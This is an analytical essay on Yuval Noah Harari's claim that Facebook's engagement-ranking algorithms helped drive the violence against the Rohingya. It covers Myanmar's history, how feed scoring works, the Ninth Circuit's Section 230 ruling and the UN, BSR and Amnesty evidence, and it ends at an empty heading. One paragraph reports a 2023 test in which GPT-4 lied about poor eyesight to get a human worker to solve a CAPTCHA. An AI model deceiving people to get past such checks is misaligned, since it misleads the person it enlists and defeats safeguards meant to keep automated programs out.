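# Yuval Noah Harari on Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya

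## The attacks on the Rohingya and Facebook's place in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State, on the west coast of Myanmar (formerly Burma), a country where almost nine in ten people are Buddhist. In 2016 and 2017 Myanmar's army attacked Rohingya villages in what it called clearance operations, killed thousands of people and drove most of the Rohingya population into Bangladesh. Most people in Myanmar who went online then used little besides Facebook, where hateful and false posts about the Rohingya were common. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that Facebook's algorithms helped to drive the violence. Others attribute most or all of it to the army, politicians and monks. People in this dispute often conflate three questions: whether the algorithms spread hatred, whether the hatred they spread changed the violence, and who is responsible.

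Much of what outsiders know about the attacks comes from a UN fact-finding mission. The mission's summary, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), draws on 875 interviews with victims and eyewitnesses, along with satellite images and authenticated video. Myanmar's government never answered the investigators' requests to enter the country, so they worked mainly from outside it.

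### How the Rohingya lost their citizenship

Myanmar's authorities deny that the Rohingya exist as a people, call them "Bengali" and treat them as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. The country's first leaders took a different view, according to the longer volume of findings from the UN Human Rights Council's mission. After independence in 1948, the law gave citizenship to anyone born in the country to parents also born there, if the family had lived there for at least two generations. Other adults could apply after five years' residence. Those rules covered most Muslims in Rakhine. In a 1954 radio address, the prime minister, U Nu, reportedly called the Rohingya "our nationals, our brethren".

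After the army seized power in 1962 under General Ne Win, belonging to the country came to mean belonging to one of its "national races", and officials increasingly regarded the Muslims of Rakhine as intruders. In 1978 more than 200,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh during an operation to register citizens and foreigners. Nearly all returned under an agreement between the two governments. A 1982 law reserved full citizenship mainly for ethnic groups that had settled in the country before 1823. The official list of those groups, which eventually grew to 135, leaves out the Rohingya.

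Under the 1982 law, anyone who was already a citizen remained one, and many other Rohingya would have qualified for one of two lower classes of citizenship, with full citizenship for the third generation. So the law on paper did not quite make the Rohingya stateless, though writers often say it did. The damage came from how officials applied it after a new junta took over in 1988. Everyone had to exchange an old registration card for a new one, but when Rohingya handed in theirs, officials reportedly kept the old cards and refused to issue new ones. About 700,000 people ended up holding temporary "white cards". President Thein Sein cancelled those too in 2015, and the Rohingya, who had voted in 2010, could not vote in the 2015 election. By then they also needed official permission to travel between townships or to marry.

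### The violence of 2012, 2016 and 2017

On 28 May 2012 a Buddhist woman, Ma Thida Htwe, was murdered in a Rakhine village. *Meta in Myanmar, Part I*, by the writer Erin Kissane, reports that a newspaper blamed Muslims for her rape and murder, and that photographs of her body began to circulate online almost at once. UN investigators later found both the rape allegation and the suspects' ethnic origin doubtful. On 3 June a crowd dragged ten Muslim men off a bus and beat them to death.

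Two waves of violence then broke out in Rakhine, in June and October. A government commission counted 192 dead and 8,614 houses destroyed, and the UN Human Rights Council's mission thought the real numbers were probably much higher. More than 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya, lost their homes, and six years later 128,000 Muslims were still living in camps and other sites they could not freely leave. The mission rejected the government's description of the violence as fighting between two communities. It found that a Rakhine nationalist party, organisations of radical monks and various officials had been inciting hatred of the Rohingya for months beforehand, and that the security forces often stood by or joined in.

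On 9 October 2016, a new Rohingya armed group, later known as the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked three border police posts and killed nine officers. The army responded with its first clearance operations, and about 87,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Soldiers and officials then pressed those who stayed to accept identity cards that the Rohingya believed would mark them as foreigners. At some meetings they told villagers to "take the card or leave the country". In early August 2017, the army flew soldiers from two light infantry divisions into Rakhine.

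On 25 August 2017 ARSA attacked again, hitting a military base and up to 30 security posts and killing twelve members of the security forces. Most of the attackers were untrained villagers with sticks and knives. Within hours the army began operations that spread to hundreds of villages. Soldiers typically arrived in the early morning, often with Rakhine men, fired into houses and set them alight. They shot people as they fled, and raped women and girls on a massive scale. At least 392 villages, 40 per cent of all settlements in northern Rakhine, were partly or wholly destroyed, while neighbouring Rakhine villages were left untouched. By mid-August 2018 nearly 725,000 Rohingya had crossed into Bangladesh. The mission took the troop build-up and the similarity of the attacks across a wide area as signs that the army's leaders had planned the campaign in advance.

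ARSA also committed atrocities. The mission held it responsible for killing dozens of suspected informants. The mission also confirmed that up to 100 Hindus were killed around 25 August, but could not establish who killed them. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* cites an Amnesty International investigation that blamed ARSA.

Nobody has an exact count of the Rohingya dead. The UN mission described up to 10,000 deaths as a conservative estimate, based on surveys of refugees in Bangladesh by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. According to Kissane's account of the surveys, about 11,000 Rohingya died in the month after 25 August 2017, about 8,000 of them by violence. Published figures therefore differ partly because some writers count all deaths and others count only killings. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, found by nine votes to six that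 Myanmar had committed genocide, and put the number killed at about 10,000, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026).

### Wirathu and the Buddhist nationalists

The best-known preacher of this anti-Muslim hatred was a monk, Ashin Wirathu. The military government jailed him in 2003 for sermons that incited violence against Muslims, and he was released in January 2012 under an amnesty for political prisoners, a few months before the killings in Rakhine. He became the most prominent figure in a Buddhist nationalist movement that worked first under the name 969 and then through a larger organisation, MaBaTha, the Association for the Protection of Race and Religion.

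The movement taught that Muslims were taking over the country through immigration, marriage and large families. Wirathu told an interviewer in 2013 that Muslims bred quickly and were violent, "like the African carp". MaBaTha first campaigned against Muslims in general and won a set of "race and religion" laws. It later targeted the Rohingya more specifically. The UN Human Rights Council's mission thought MaBaTha had wide public support, partly because it also ran blood drives, vocational training and other charity work.

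Facebook was one of MaBaTha's many channels. The group also produced at least ten journals and magazines, gave away inflammatory videos at pagodas and sermons, and spread its views through Buddhist Sunday schools. Wirathu also preached in person, and he held mass sermons in northern Rakhine in May and July 2017, shortly before the worst of the violence.

On 30 June 2014 an online news report accused two Muslim teashop owners, by name, of raping a Buddhist woman. Wirathu reposted it on his Facebook page with the warning that "all Burmans must be ready". Rioting broke out in the city of Mandalay the next day and two people died. The woman reportedly admitted later that she had made the story up. The government reportedly blocked Facebook in the city to stop the incitement, so officials at least believed that the platform mattered. But people who followed Wirathu could have seen his post without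 a ranking algorithm, so it is unclear how much the algorithm contributed to the riot.

### How Facebook came to stand for the internet

Until 2011 the military government censored the press heavily and kept internet access too expensive for all but a few. According to Kissane, the price of a SIM card fell from about $2,000 in 2009 to $250 in 2012 and $1.50 in 2014. The scholar Matt Schissler says it fell from nearly $1,000 to just over $1 by early 2014. Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar received licences in 2014 to compete with the state operator. Mobile subscriptions rose from about 1 per 100 people in 2010 to 56 in 2014 and 96 in 2016.

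Many of these new users had never used a desktop computer, a search engine or e-mail. Facebook had a version of its app that used little data, and Telenor let its customers use Facebook without paying for data, an arrangement known as zero-rating. Phone shops also helped customers join. In 2015 a shopkeeper told the writer Craig Mod that he estimated nine in ten customers wanted Facebook and that half of them did not know how to open an account, so he opened it for them. One farmer Mod met had not turned on his radio in years and got most of his news from Facebook. Newspapers, ministries and the army also published there.

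In July 2016 Facebook and the state operator, MPT, launched two more free services. Free Basics let people use a simple version of Facebook and a few other sites without paying for data, and Facebook Flex did the same for a text-only version of Facebook. Free Basics ran until September 2017, so it covered almost exactly the period of the two clearance operations.

The number of Facebook users in Myanmar is uncertain. Kissane puts monthly users at a little over 7 million in 2015 and at least 15 million in 2017, and links the rise to the free services. A count of 10 million from June 2016, cited by the UN Human Rights Council's mission, suggests that part of that growth came before them. By 2018 experts were estimating about 20 million users in a country of more than 50 million people. Some American news outlets printed 30 million, a figure Kissane doubts. Schissler found sources that put the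 share of phone owners who actively used Facebook anywhere from 35 to 85 per cent. Some of the confusion comes from counting accounts as people, since one person can hold several accounts. Some sources reported more Myanmar accounts than inhabitants.

Facebook dominated social media in Myanmar. "Social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media", the UN mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). But in 2012, when mobs were burning Rohingya homes, a SIM card still cost about $250 and Facebook could have reached only a small part of the population directly. By August 2017 it reached perhaps a third. Private messaging was also popular, with an estimated 18 million people on the app Viber in 2017, and chain messages can spread between friends without a ranked feed.

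### How a feed ranked by engagement works

A Facebook user's friends, groups and followed pages produce far more posts than anyone will read, so the company's software ranks them separately for each user. It ranks them by engagement, meaning what users do with a post.

First the software collects the posts that a given user might see. For each one it estimates how likely that user is to like it, comment on it or share it, going by what the user has done before and how other people have responded to the post so far. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which the company sets according to how much it values that kind of response, and adds up the results:

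score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a share × chance of a share)

Finally, it sorts the posts from highest to lowest score. Most people read only the top of their feed, so they are unlikely to see posts with low scores. Facebook's real system used many more signals than these three, and the company changed the weights over the years. Software that recommends groups, pages or videos can work in much the same way, but it picks from things the user has not chosen to follow.

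In this example, all the numbers are invented. One post advertises a cooking class and another spreads a hateful rumour. The software shows each post to 1,000 people, and the rumour draws four times as many reactions. A like has a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10.

| | Cooking class | Hateful rumour |
|---|---|---|
| People who see it in the first round | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Likes | 40 | 100 |
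| Comments | 8 | 60 |
| Shares | 2 | 40 |
| All reactions | 50 | 200 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 800 |
| People who see it in the second round | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Reactions in the second round, at the same rates | 50 | 1,600 |

The rumour has four times the reactions but eight times the weighted total, because more of its reactions are comments and shares. Dividing by the 1,000 viewers gives an average score of 0.8 for the rumour and 0.1 for the class. Suppose both posts then compete for a place in the feeds of 10,000 more users. Because of its higher score, the rumour appears near the top for 8,000 of them and the class for only 1,000. (Real feeds do not distribute views in strict proportion to scores, because a post's reach also depends on what it competes with.) If people respond as they did before, the rumour gets 1,600 more reactions and the class gets 50. That is 32 times as many for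 the rumour, and they add to the data the software uses to measure how much people engage with it.

This can happen without anyone at the company liking the rumour or even knowing about it. The formula doesn't account for whether a post is true, and a comment that calls the rumour a lie adds as much to the post's total as one that supports it.

The algorithm was not responsible for all 8,000 views, because forty people chose to share the rumour. Suppose a feed that showed the newest posts first would have carried it to 3,000 of the second-round users. The amplification, meaning the extra reach the algorithm gave the rumour, is then the other 5,000. Calculating that figure for a real post in Myanmar would require Facebook's records of who saw it and why, and the UN Human Rights Council's mission could not get even country-level data from the company on how hate speech spread.

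## Harari's argument that the algorithms made the decisions

Harari, in *Nexus*, does not try to calculate how much extra reach the algorithms gave to hateful posts. He is more interested in who chose them. Chapter 6 has the subtitle "How Computers Are Different from Printing Presses", and its argument about Myanmar runs roughly as follows:

1. People, among them Wirathu, wrote the hateful posts.
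2. Facebook's algorithms chose which posts to put at the top of each user's feed and which groups to suggest.
3. The algorithms could have promoted other things, such as sermons on compassion or cooking classes.
4. Nobody at Facebook ordered them to promote hatred. Executives gave them the goal of increasing engagement, and they learned by trial and error that outrage achieved it.
5. Choosing which of other people's words the public will see is an editor's job, and a printing press makes no such choice. So in 2016–17 the algorithms acted like newspaper editors, and they share the blame for what followed.

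The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* reprints a passage in which Harari calls the algorithms "more akin to newspaper editors than to printing presses". Printing presses have spread hatred too, but a person chose each text they printed. Elsewhere in the book, Harari describes how print spread the belief in a worldwide conspiracy of witches, which led to the execution of 40,000 to 50,000 people in early modern Europe.

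Bajaj's collection of highlights, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, records a second comparison, with the church leaders who shaped the New Testament by drawing up lists of recommended Christian texts, though they had not written it. Harari also cites an estimate that algorithms auto-played 53 per cent of all videos watched in Myanmar, and concludes that people were not choosing what to see. That conclusion goes too far, because a viewer can stop a video that starts by itself, and people presumably started the other 47 per cent on their own. According to Heroic's *The Chaos Machine*, Harari also draws on the journalist Max Fisher's book of the same name, a critical history of the social media companies.

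### Facebook's admission and the two monks

In 2018, a report that Facebook had commissioned found that the company had not done enough in Myanmar. Facebook agreed that "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". Harari argues that this statement sounds like a confession but puts most of the responsibility on users. In his view, it implies that Facebook's worst fault was failing to moderate what users wrote, and leaves out what the company's own algorithms did.

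Harari has a point, because a company can both leave up a post it should have removed and show it to people who would not otherwise have seen it. In its statement, Facebook admits only to leaving posts up. More moderators who read Burmese would have helped remove them, but the ranking would still have favoured any hateful posts that they missed and users reacted to.

To show that the algorithms could have promoted different content, Harari contrasts Wirathu with another Buddhist monk, the abbot Vithuddha, who sheltered more than 800 Muslims in his monastery. When rioters demanded that he hand over the Muslims, Vithuddha reminded the rioters of Buddhist teaching on compassion and said they would have to kill him as well. Harari writes that "the algorithms were the kingmakers" in the online contest for attention between men like these.

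The example is weaker than it looks. The rescue appears to date from the anti-Muslim riots of March 2013 in Meiktila, a town in central Myanmar far from Rakhine. The first clearance operations came more than three years later. Vithuddha's courage at the monastery also doesn't show that he, or anyone like him, was posting sermons in 2016 that the algorithms passed over. If there were few such posts, a different ranking would have had few compassionate sermons to promote. It could still have promoted cooking classes or shown people less of Wirathu, and either would be enough for Harari's argument.

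### Intelligence without consciousness

Harari expects readers to object that software can't make decisions because it has no mind. He answers by distinguishing intelligence, which he defines as the ability to attain goals, from consciousness, the ability to have feelings such as pain, pleasure, love and hate. The two usually go together in humans, but he counts bacteria and plants as intelligent and not conscious, because they find food and avoid enemies apparently without feeling anything. On these definitions, an algorithm can be good at increasing engagement without hating anyone.

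Harari compares the Facebook case with a 2023 test of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Researchers gave the model the goal of passing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model got a human worker to solve it by falsely claiming to have poor eyesight. In both cases, he argues, people set the goal and the machine had considerable freedom in how to reach it.

The comparison with GPT-4 makes Facebook's older ranking software look more sophisticated than it was. GPT-4 produced a lie that suited a particular conversation, while Facebook's software only scored and sorted posts, which requires no plan or concept of outrage. So "deliberately" is too strong a word in Harari's claim that a Facebook algorithm can "decide to deliberately spread outrageous conspiracy theories".

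His broader point, that software can promote hatred no executive asked for, holds without it. Such promotion is an example of what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a system a goal that matches what people really want. Harari discusses the problem in a later chapter and takes some of his examples from war. He says Napoleon pursued short-term military goals that did not serve France's long-term interests.

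### How much blame he assigns

*Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus* (2025) copies out a passage from pages 199–200 in which Harari blames people before he discusses the algorithms' share. Harari writes that hatred of the Rohingya existed before Facebook, and that "the greatest share of blame" belongs to humans like Wirathu and the military chiefs, as well as the leaders of ARSA, the Rohingya armed group, "who sparked that round of violence". He gives some responsibility to Facebook's engineers and executives, because they wrote the algorithms, gave them too much power and failed to moderate them. He then says that if the algorithms themselves bear even one per cent of the blame, this would be the first ethnic cleansing partly due to a nonhuman intelligence.

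Harari never estimates the algorithms' share of the blame. His figure of one per cent is hypothetical, and his claim about history requires only that the share be above zero. But the five steps do not establish even that, because they do not show that the promoted posts made any difference to what happened in Rakhine. Some reviewers think he overstates Facebook's effect. His remark about ARSA also needs care, since the UN mission found signs that the army had planned the 2017 campaign before ARSA attacked.

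### Agent or tool

Harari has since applied the same idea to AI in general. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with *Noema*, he says that people decide what to print on a press and which cities to bomb, whereas an AI can start making such decisions itself. His examples include banks that use AI to decide on loans and employers that use it to decide whom to hire. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that he said at a public event in London on 5 October 2026 that "AIs are agents, not tools", and that with nuclear energy a human still decides whether to produce cheap electricity or mass death.

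Meta set the goal of Facebook's algorithms and could change it, which is a problem for calling them agents. The company chooses the weights in the scoring formula, and with the same weights and data the software will produce essentially the same ranking. So Harari's claim that the algorithms could have promoted sermons on compassion can only mean that they would have done so if Meta had set them up differently or if users had behaved differently. A human editor can realise, without new instructions from the owner, that a story may get somebody killed, but a formula for predicting clicks and comments has no way to take that into account.

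On this view, Meta made the decisions, and Harari's wording may even help the company. He suggests elsewhere in *Nexus* that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence". Saying that an alien intelligence promoted the hatred makes it look as if Meta's executives lost control of the system, when they were running it and making money from it.

Harari expects many readers to insist that everything the algorithms did came from engineers' code and executives' business models. He replies that soldiers have a genetic code and follow orders from above, and can still make independent decisions.

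The analogy is a good answer to the charge that Harari excuses Meta. An officer who orders a crime is no less guilty because the soldier who commits it also had a choice. Calling the algorithms agents therefore need not reduce the company's responsibility. Harari confuses this point by talking in percentages, because if the algorithms get one per cent of the blame, only ninety-nine per cent is left for everyone else.

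The analogy does less to show that the algorithms were agents. Facebook's algorithms could not understand an order, refuse it or answer for it afterwards, as soldiers can, and anyone who wants them to work differently has to go to Meta. It seems more accurate to say that the algorithms made millions of individual selections that no employee made or foresaw, and that Meta decided to have them select posts in that way and to keep doing so.

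### What Meta encouraged and what it knew

Kissane covers many of the same events but holds Meta responsible, and rejects the idea that it merely moderated badly in a country it paid little attention to. *Meta in Myanmar, Part IV* argues that the company's recommendation algorithms and financial incentive programmes wrecked Myanmar's new online public sphere. According to Kissane, Meta also let a huge covert influence operation thrive there in the run-up to the worst violence, although the company knew of similar campaigns that used fake likes, comments and pages.

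Two Rohingya women who sued Meta in the United States went further and argued that the company helped to create the hatred. They described likes, comments and shares as "social rewards". The court that heard their appeal gave the example of a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then a false claim about a Rohingya conspiracy. The user sees that the conspiracy gets more reactions, and learns to post more conspiracies and fewer recipes. If that is right, the ranking affected what people wrote as well as what they read, and Harari concedes too much when he treats the posts as simply the users' work. The theory is plausible for ordinary users who enjoy attention, but it explains less about Wirathu, who was preaching against Muslims years before Facebook reached Myanmar.

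Neither Harari nor the two women say that Meta wanted to harm the Rohingya. The women alleged that it adjusted its algorithms to keep people on the site and show them more advertisements. Harari, more charitably, writes that the technology companies "were repeatedly warned", but that their executives believed truth would win in the end if more people could speak freely.

Some of the warnings were specific to Myanmar. In 2015 David Madden, founder of a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform might play the part that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide.

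Good intentions matter a great deal if a company in that position is accused of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group, but they are no defence to negligence. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care to prevent a harm it could foresee, and every warning made this harm easier to foresee. A defender of Meta could reply that the company could not learn from a general warning about hate speech that its ranking formula was part of the problem, or what to replace it with. But a company that has heard such a warning can be expected to check, and only Meta had the data to do so.

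### The Rohingya lawsuit and Section 230

American courts have not decided whether Meta was negligent. In 2021, a refugee who had fled Myanmar after the military detained her father filed a class action against Meta, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. A second woman joined later. They asked for at least $150 billion, but a federal district court dismissed the suit because they had filed it too late.

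On 28 April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else has provided. The women had tried to avoid the law by arguing that Facebook was a badly designed product. The judges looked instead at what the women thought Meta should have done differently, and rejected each part of the complaint:

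| What the women said was wrong with Facebook | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| It amplified extreme posts | Matching users with content is publishing, even if the user did not ask for it |
| It encouraged users to write extreme posts | Meta made no "material contribution" to the posts |
| Users could not report posts in Burmese | This is a complaint about moderation, which Section 230 also covers |

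The women also asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent of Section 230. According to Internet Cases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*, the women's expert could not find any Myanmar case about a social media company, and the judges concluded that Myanmar's interest in protecting its people was real but had too little basis in its law.

Because the case never reached trial, the judges assumed the women's factual claims were true, so the ruling is not evidence either way about what the algorithms did. It does complicate Harari's comparison with newspaper editors, at least in American law. He uses the comparison to show that users are not the only ones to blame, but the Ninth Circuit treats the resemblance as a reason to protect Meta, because publishers choose and arrange other people's words. A printed newspaper does not have this protection for what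 its editors choose to run.

All three judges thought their court's earlier decisions, which bound them, had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would have limited the word "publisher" to traditional decisions such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter something. Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* quotes Berzon's view that the word should not cover activities that "promote or recommend content". Judge Ryan Nelson wrote separately that the court had turned the law into an all-purpose shield for internet platforms. The law professor Eric Goldman disagrees with the criticism. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, he calls the facts a terrible tragedy but a straightforward case for immunity.

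Another American court, the Third Circuit, ruled differently in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. A few weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the Constitution's guarantee of free speech can protect the way platforms select and arrange posts. It is hard to see why a feed should count as the company's own expression when the government tries to regulate it but only as other people's information when somebody sues.

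In May 2026 the two women asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before eleven of its judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed the request in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The dismissal stands unless the eleven judges or the Supreme Court overturns it.

Other plaintiffs have had more success. In *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies accountability*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes jury verdicts against both companies and sees them as an opening for more suits over product design. In August the Ninth Circuit let some 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction go ahead, though Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, notes that the court did not rule on Section 230. Those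 suits concern harm to the product's users, whereas the Rohingya were attacked by other people. Even without Section 230, the two women would therefore have to prove that what Facebook showed people in Myanmar contributed to the destruction of their villages.

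## The evidence that Facebook's algorithms spread anti-Rohingya content

The evidence about what Facebook's algorithms did in Myanmar comes from outside the courts, mostly from the 2018 UN mission, an assessment Facebook paid for that year, and a 2022 Amnesty International report. All three found a great deal of hatred on the platform. That alone does not prove that the algorithms amplified it, because a hateful post can reach millions of people through followers and friends.

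### The UN mission: "significant" or "determining"

The UN Human Rights Council's mission set out to investigate abuses by Myanmar's security forces, and Facebook was a side question. The investigators accepted a finding when they had "reasonable grounds" for it, meaning enough reliable first-hand information, consistent with other information, for an ordinarily prudent person to conclude that something had happened. Interviews with survivors can easily meet that standard for a finding that a village was burned, but survivors could not tell the investigators how Facebook's software had ranked a post.

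The mission's summary of August 2018 has one short paragraph on social media. The investigators wrote that "the role of social media is significant" and called Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". They wanted an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence. The paragraph does not mention ranking or recommendations. The word "Facebook" appears 289 times in the mission's longer volume, but according to Asia Times, most of those mentions only cite posts by soldiers, officials or other public figures.

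The stronger phrase, "determining role", comes from the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman. TRT World's *UN investigators cite Facebook role in Rohingya crisis* (2018) reports that he told journalists in Geneva on 12 March that social media had played such a role in Myanmar and had "substantively contributed to the level of acrimony and dissension and conflict" among the public. He was explaining public hostility, not the army's decision to attack. When the mission published its findings five months later, it used the milder word "significant". That word is the better guide to what the mission concluded, and it describes the role of the platform as a whole, not its algorithms.

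### The assessment Facebook paid for

Facebook commissioned a study from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), an organisation that advises companies on human rights. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) draws on two visits to Myanmar, conversations with about 60 people, and interviews with Facebook employees. Facebook organised the meetings on one of the visits and commented on the findings before publication, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR said it had not carried out an audit or examined all of Facebook's data.

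BSR found that people were using Facebook to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". One interviewee said the problem was the context rather than Facebook. BSR warned against overestimating Facebook's link to the abuses, because attention to the company could distract from the government and the army.

UN principles on business and human rights distinguish between companies that cause a harm, companies that contribute to it, and companies linked to it only through their products. The first two have a duty to help repair the damage. BSR put Facebook in the third category for hate speech, reasoning that users were the ones breaking the platform's rules.

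That reasoning leaves out the ranking, which Facebook does itself. BSR was also more willing to credit Facebook for benefits. It wrote that if Facebook developed digital payments or an online marketplace for Myanmar, the company would have "contributed to the positive impact". The news feed is a Facebook product too, so it is hard to see why the company would be only linked to the feed's bad effects and not a contributor to them.

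News outlets reported the assessment as an admission of guilt, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objects that the assessment's findings differ from that account. The best-known admission, "we weren't doing enough", came from Facebook's statement about the assessment.

BSR found that most people in Myanmar passed on a post by copying and pasting the text instead of pressing the share button, which makes amplification harder to measure. They also spread rumours through secret groups and Facebook's private messaging service. If a thousand people paste the same rumour, Facebook's software ranks a thousand separate posts, each with its own reactions. The software still determines how high each copy appears, but people do much of the spreading themselves.

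BSR recommended that Facebook use its own data to study how hate speech spread in Myanmar. In its response, Facebook (2018) agreed that publishing more data about enforcement was valuable. It reported that it had taken action on about 64,000 pieces of content in the third quarter of 2018, but this count cannot show how the posts had reached people.

### Amnesty International's witnesses

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the fullest case that Facebook's algorithms spread anti-Rohingya content. It concludes that the algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, and that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm. Under the UN principles, Amnesty International therefore puts Meta in a more serious category than BSR did and holds that Meta owes the survivors a remedy.

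Between February and June 2022, the organisation's researchers interviewed ten Rohingya activists and refugees, most of them in camps in Bangladesh. They also interviewed twelve other people, including former Meta employees, Myanmar campaigners, academics and lawyers. Meta would not answer questions about the years before 2017, citing the lawsuits against it.

An aid worker who had worked with Rohingya communities in Rakhine, whom the researchers call Michael, remembered "a mountain of hatred and disinformation" on Facebook in 2017. He said "that's all that was on people's news feeds in Myanmar at the time". After he gave an interview about the violence, someone posted a picture of his passport with a diatribe against him, and other users called for his death. The UN warned him to leave the country at once.

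Sawyeddollah, a young Rohingya activist, said he saw more and more posts claiming that there were no Rohingya in Myanmar, or that "Bengalis" would take control of the country. He reported one of them, and Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. Another refugee, a community educator, said he had reported anti-Rohingya posts more than 100 times since 2014 without result.

These people were remembering events from five years earlier, and some were campaigning for compensation from Meta. Their accounts agree with what others recorded at the time, and are good evidence of what Rohingya users saw, but weaker evidence of why those users saw it. Sawyeddollah noticed the increase after he added people from other ethnic groups as friends, and a feed that showed the newest posts first would also have shown him what his new friends wrote.

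### Counting hateful posts

Amnesty International also compiles several counts of hateful material. The counts come from the UN mission, the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (a charity that supports journalists), the researcher Raymond Serrato, and a joint investigation by Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
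|---|---|---|
| UN mission | Public accounts, pages and groups | More than 150 that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or the Rohingya |
| Institute for War and Peace Reporting | Hate speech over two years, to September 2017 | The vast majority was on social media, particularly Facebook, and most of it targeted Muslims or the Rohingya |
| Serrato | 15,000 posts, from June 2016 onwards, in a group of 55,000 MaBaTha supporters | Interactions with posts tripled on 24 and 25 August 2017 |
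| Reuters and Berkeley | Material on Facebook in August 2018 | More than 1,000 attacks on the Rohingya and other Muslims, some of them online since 2012 |

All of this evidence comes from Myanmar, and most of it from the relevant years. But the counts measure how much hatred people posted and how strongly others reacted, not how much Facebook's algorithms amplified it. Serrato's figure is the most striking, but ARSA attacked on 25 August, and supporters of a Buddhist nationalist movement would have reacted to that news however Facebook had arranged their feeds.

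A post by Tun Lwin, a well-known meteorologist, raises the same difficulty. He urged people to unite against a "common enemy" and secure Myanmar's "west gate". By August 2018 the post had 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares. Tun Lwin had more than 1.5 million followers, so the reactions equalled only about 3 per cent of that number. He could have drawn them without help from an algorithm, although Facebook's ranking was built to promote posts with that much engagement.

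### The stickers that backfired

The most direct evidence about how Facebook ranked posts in Myanmar comes from an attempt to reduce hatred. In 2014 local groups ran a campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", which encouraged people to answer hate speech with messages of restraint. After the Mandalay riots, Facebook turned the campaign's artwork into stickers that users could add to hateful posts, including one that read "Think before you share".

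An activist who had helped promote the campaign told Amnesty International that Facebook's algorithms counted each sticker as another sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed it to more people. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* likewise cites members of the coalition behind the campaign, who said the stickers "carried significant weight" in how Facebook distributed posts.

The activists did not have Facebook's records, so they could not say how many extra people saw a post because of a sticker. Their explanation is still believable because it fits how engagement ranking works. It also concerns Myanmar, though it dates from about two years before the first clearance operations.

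### Payments to publishers

Amnesty International argues that Meta also gave people a financial reason to spread hatred. One of its examples is Instant Articles, a programme in which Facebook hosted publishers' articles in its app and let the publishers earn advertising money from them. A publisher can profit this way from a false story about the Rohingya without having any view of them, and a ranking based on engagement helps the story reach readers.

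The payments could affect what people chose to write, whereas amplification through ranking affected who read it. To test the charge about payments, an investigator would need to know whether publishers in Myanmar earned more from stories attacking the Rohingya than from their other work.

### What Facebook's employees wrote

The Facebook Papers contain the best evidence about the algorithms themselves, because people who worked with the company's data wrote them. In August 2019 one employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that recommendations, virality and the pursuit of engagement were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on Facebook.

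"We Are Responsible for Viral Content", a memo from December 2019, explains part of how Facebook's algorithms spread content. The ranking system separately predicted what each user might pass on to others. The memo reports that in recent experiments, removing the models behind these predictions had reduced misinformation and hate by the company's measures. This is the strongest piece of evidence for amplification, because such an experiment compares what happens with and without part of the algorithm. The memo also confirms that a comment saying "you hate a thing" could count in a post's favour, as the Panzagar activists had suspected.

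Nothing in the memo ties those experiments to Myanmar. They took place about two years after the Rohingya fled, and the software had changed by then. The memo's author also asked what happens when a company introduces virality in places where people already "believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups", and answered "we don't know".

Most of the other internal evidence has the same limits. One document describes a test account in the United States that followed respectable conservative pages. After two days Facebook was recommending conspiracy content to it, and in less than a week, material from the QAnon conspiracy movement. Kissane also points out that Haugen's disclosures consist of documents that contradict Meta's public statements, so they may omit the views of employees who disagreed.

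Amnesty International sometimes claims more than the documents support. It writes that the algorithms deliver incitement "directly to the people most likely to act upon" it, but the memos it quotes describe software that predicted engagement. A person who is likely to share a hateful post is not necessarily likely to commit violence.

### The 64 per cent figure

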